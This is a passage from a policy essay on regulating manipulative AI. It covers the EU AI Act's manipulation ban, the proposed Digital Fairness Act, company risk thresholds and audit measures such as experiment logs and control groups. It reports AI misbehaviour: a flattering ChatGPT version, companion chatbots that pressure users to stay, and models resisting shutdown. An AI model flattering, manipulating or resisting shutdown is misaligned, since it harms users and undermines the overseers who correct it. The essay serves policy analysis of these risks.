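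The Act also places duties on companies that develop the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as biological ones. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", which should rule out relying on a single test before release. But the code's safety chapter applies to model providers rather than to every company that builds a product with a model. A shop that adds its own sales instructions and reply-selection program to a tested model might therefore never run a comparable test.

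Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission began enforcing the duties on advanced models and the ban on manipulation on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff; by comparison, Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini 3 Pro alone has twelve authors.

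### Small harms to millions of people

If a shopping assistant manipulates ten million customers into spending an extra €3 each, they lose €30 million in total, the same as if a fraudster took €30,000 from each of a thousand people. The fraud clearly causes significant harm, but it is much less clear whether the shopping assistant does.

The guidelines give some support to both answers. They treat the number of people affected as a factor in whether harm is significant, and the ban mentions harm to groups as well as individuals. But the guidelines also say that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A loss of €3 is unlikely to meet that condition, however many people suffer it.

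Small losses could become significant if they are repeated. The text of Recital 29 on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes harms that "may be accumulated over time". If the assistant cost the same customer €3 every week for five years, she would lose about €780, which might be significant for her. The average refund in the Amazon settlement, about $43 a person, falls between those two amounts. A regulator might have struggled to apply Article 5 to Amazon's cancellation screens even if an AI system had designed them.

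The ban seems better suited to harm that is rare but severe. In one of the guidelines' examples, a wellness chatbot that encourages dangerous exercise would break the ban if it could be expected to cause some users serious health problems. By the same reasoning, a flattering chatbot that does no lasting damage to most people could break the ban if it was likely to push a few into a crisis and its developer had not taken suitable precautions.

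Small shifts in political opinion are the hardest case. A chatbot that moved opinion by one percentage point, as in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, would affect each voter only slightly, and it is debatable whether a changed opinion harms the voter at all. The guidelines treat broader harm to society mainly as an addition to physical, psychological or financial harm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

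European consumer law may deal better with small losses. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban, in Article 10, would apply to every trader with an online interface. As summarised there, the ban does not require significant harm, so a trick that costs each customer €3 could be illegal.

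The proposal also has a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. Known tricks could then be corrected sooner. But a company that tests new designs every week could still move to one not yet on the list, intentionally or not. The general ban is therefore important, even though a regulator would have to argue each case.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also point out that the proposal explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A companion app that pressures someone into staying after they say goodbye could then be acting unfairly even if it never asks for money. They welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist but think that power should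 cover the whole list, including offline practices. They leave open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents.

In cases that affect much of the EU, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls even that short, given how many companies would have to redesign their websites. The proposal covers how businesses treat consumers, so it probably would not apply to a chatbot that covertly promotes a political view.

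### Company thresholds and outside assessors

Some developers set their own limits. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory.

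Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, lists manipulation under misuse. That category fits a propagandist who rents a powerful model, but it doesn't fit the April 2025 ChatGPT update, where the problem came from the developer's own training. After that update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, which addresses problems that come from training more directly. A developer needs both kinds of rule, because a model that is safe in its normal product can still be a powerful tool for someone who wants to misuse it.

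Company rules also depend on the company to apply them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An employee who finds that a profitable model manipulates people has to persuade colleagues who want to release it, as Amazon's designers and OpenAI's Model Behavior team discovered.

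In late 2026, some developers began giving outside assessors continuing access instead of a single look before launch. This could catch much of what one-time tests miss, if the access is broad enough. An assessor who could only talk to the finished chatbot would have seen that HH was flattering, but not why. To find the cause, she would have needed to see the reward signals, the A/B test results and the rejected versions. Assessors would also need the freedom to publish, since a company may be able to overrule a private warning as easily as one from its own staff.

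### Measures aimed at speed

Regulators could also act on the search itself by requiring companies to open their experiment logs, keep long-run control groups, limit optimisation for engagement or release changes more slowly. The evidence for these measures is indirect and comes mostly from companies that did something similar for their own reasons.

A log would record which versions a company tested, what it measured and which version it kept. In the Amazon case, the FTC obtained such information only by investigating. But a company that starts 100 new treatments every business day would log about 26,000 a year. To review them all, each of the EU's 36 evaluators would have to cover more than 700 a year for that company alone. They would need a rule for choosing which tests to review, such as opening those in which sales and refund requests both rose.

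Companies would object that logs reveal trade secrets. Confidential audits could partly address this objection. A more serious problem is that audits might discourage companies from looking for harm. Amazon's research on mistaken sign-ups became evidence against it, so another company might decide not to do such research. An audit rule would therefore work better if it also required companies to measure certain things, such as how many new subscribers never use the service.

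A long-run control group is a random set of users who don't receive a company's changes for a year or more. It would reveal the combined effect of many changes, each with an effect too small for its own test to detect. Facebook has shown that large companies can do this by keeping 0.5% of its users in a long-running group that sees almost no advertisements. If OpenAI had put the same share of ChatGPT's weekly users in a control group in April 2025, the group would have had 2.5 million people. By the sample-size rule, a group that large could reveal a rise of about a tenth in something as rare as signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI estimated for 0.07% of its users.

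However, the control group would go without improvements, including some that make the product safer. The company would also have to keep an old model running and analyse private conversations for signs of illness. Small companies could not do this because they have too few users to detect rare harm.

Limits on optimising for engagement would stop a company from training or selecting a chatbot by how long people talk to it. This would remove the reward for pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. But people also spend more time with a product because it is useful, and a company that could not measure time might use thumbs-up ratings or returning users instead, measures that contributed to OpenAI's decision to release HH. The limits also would not have affected Amazon, which counted sign-ups. Requiring a second measure, such as the honesty score that Baidu used alongside clicks, may be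 more promising.

Slower rollouts would give people time to react before a change reaches everyone, and would record more of the slow learning that a two-week test misses. They would also delay useful changes, and most changes that companies test have nothing to do with manipulation. A delay would be easier to justify for a few risky kinds of change, such as new cancellation screens or a new reward signal for a chatbot.

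A delay also helps only if someone measures the right thing during it. A month of public use did not expose the flattery of GG, the version of ChatGPT before HH. Any required delay would need an exception for withdrawing a harmful version. Without one, the rule would have kept HH in use for months, even though OpenAI could replace it in about a day.
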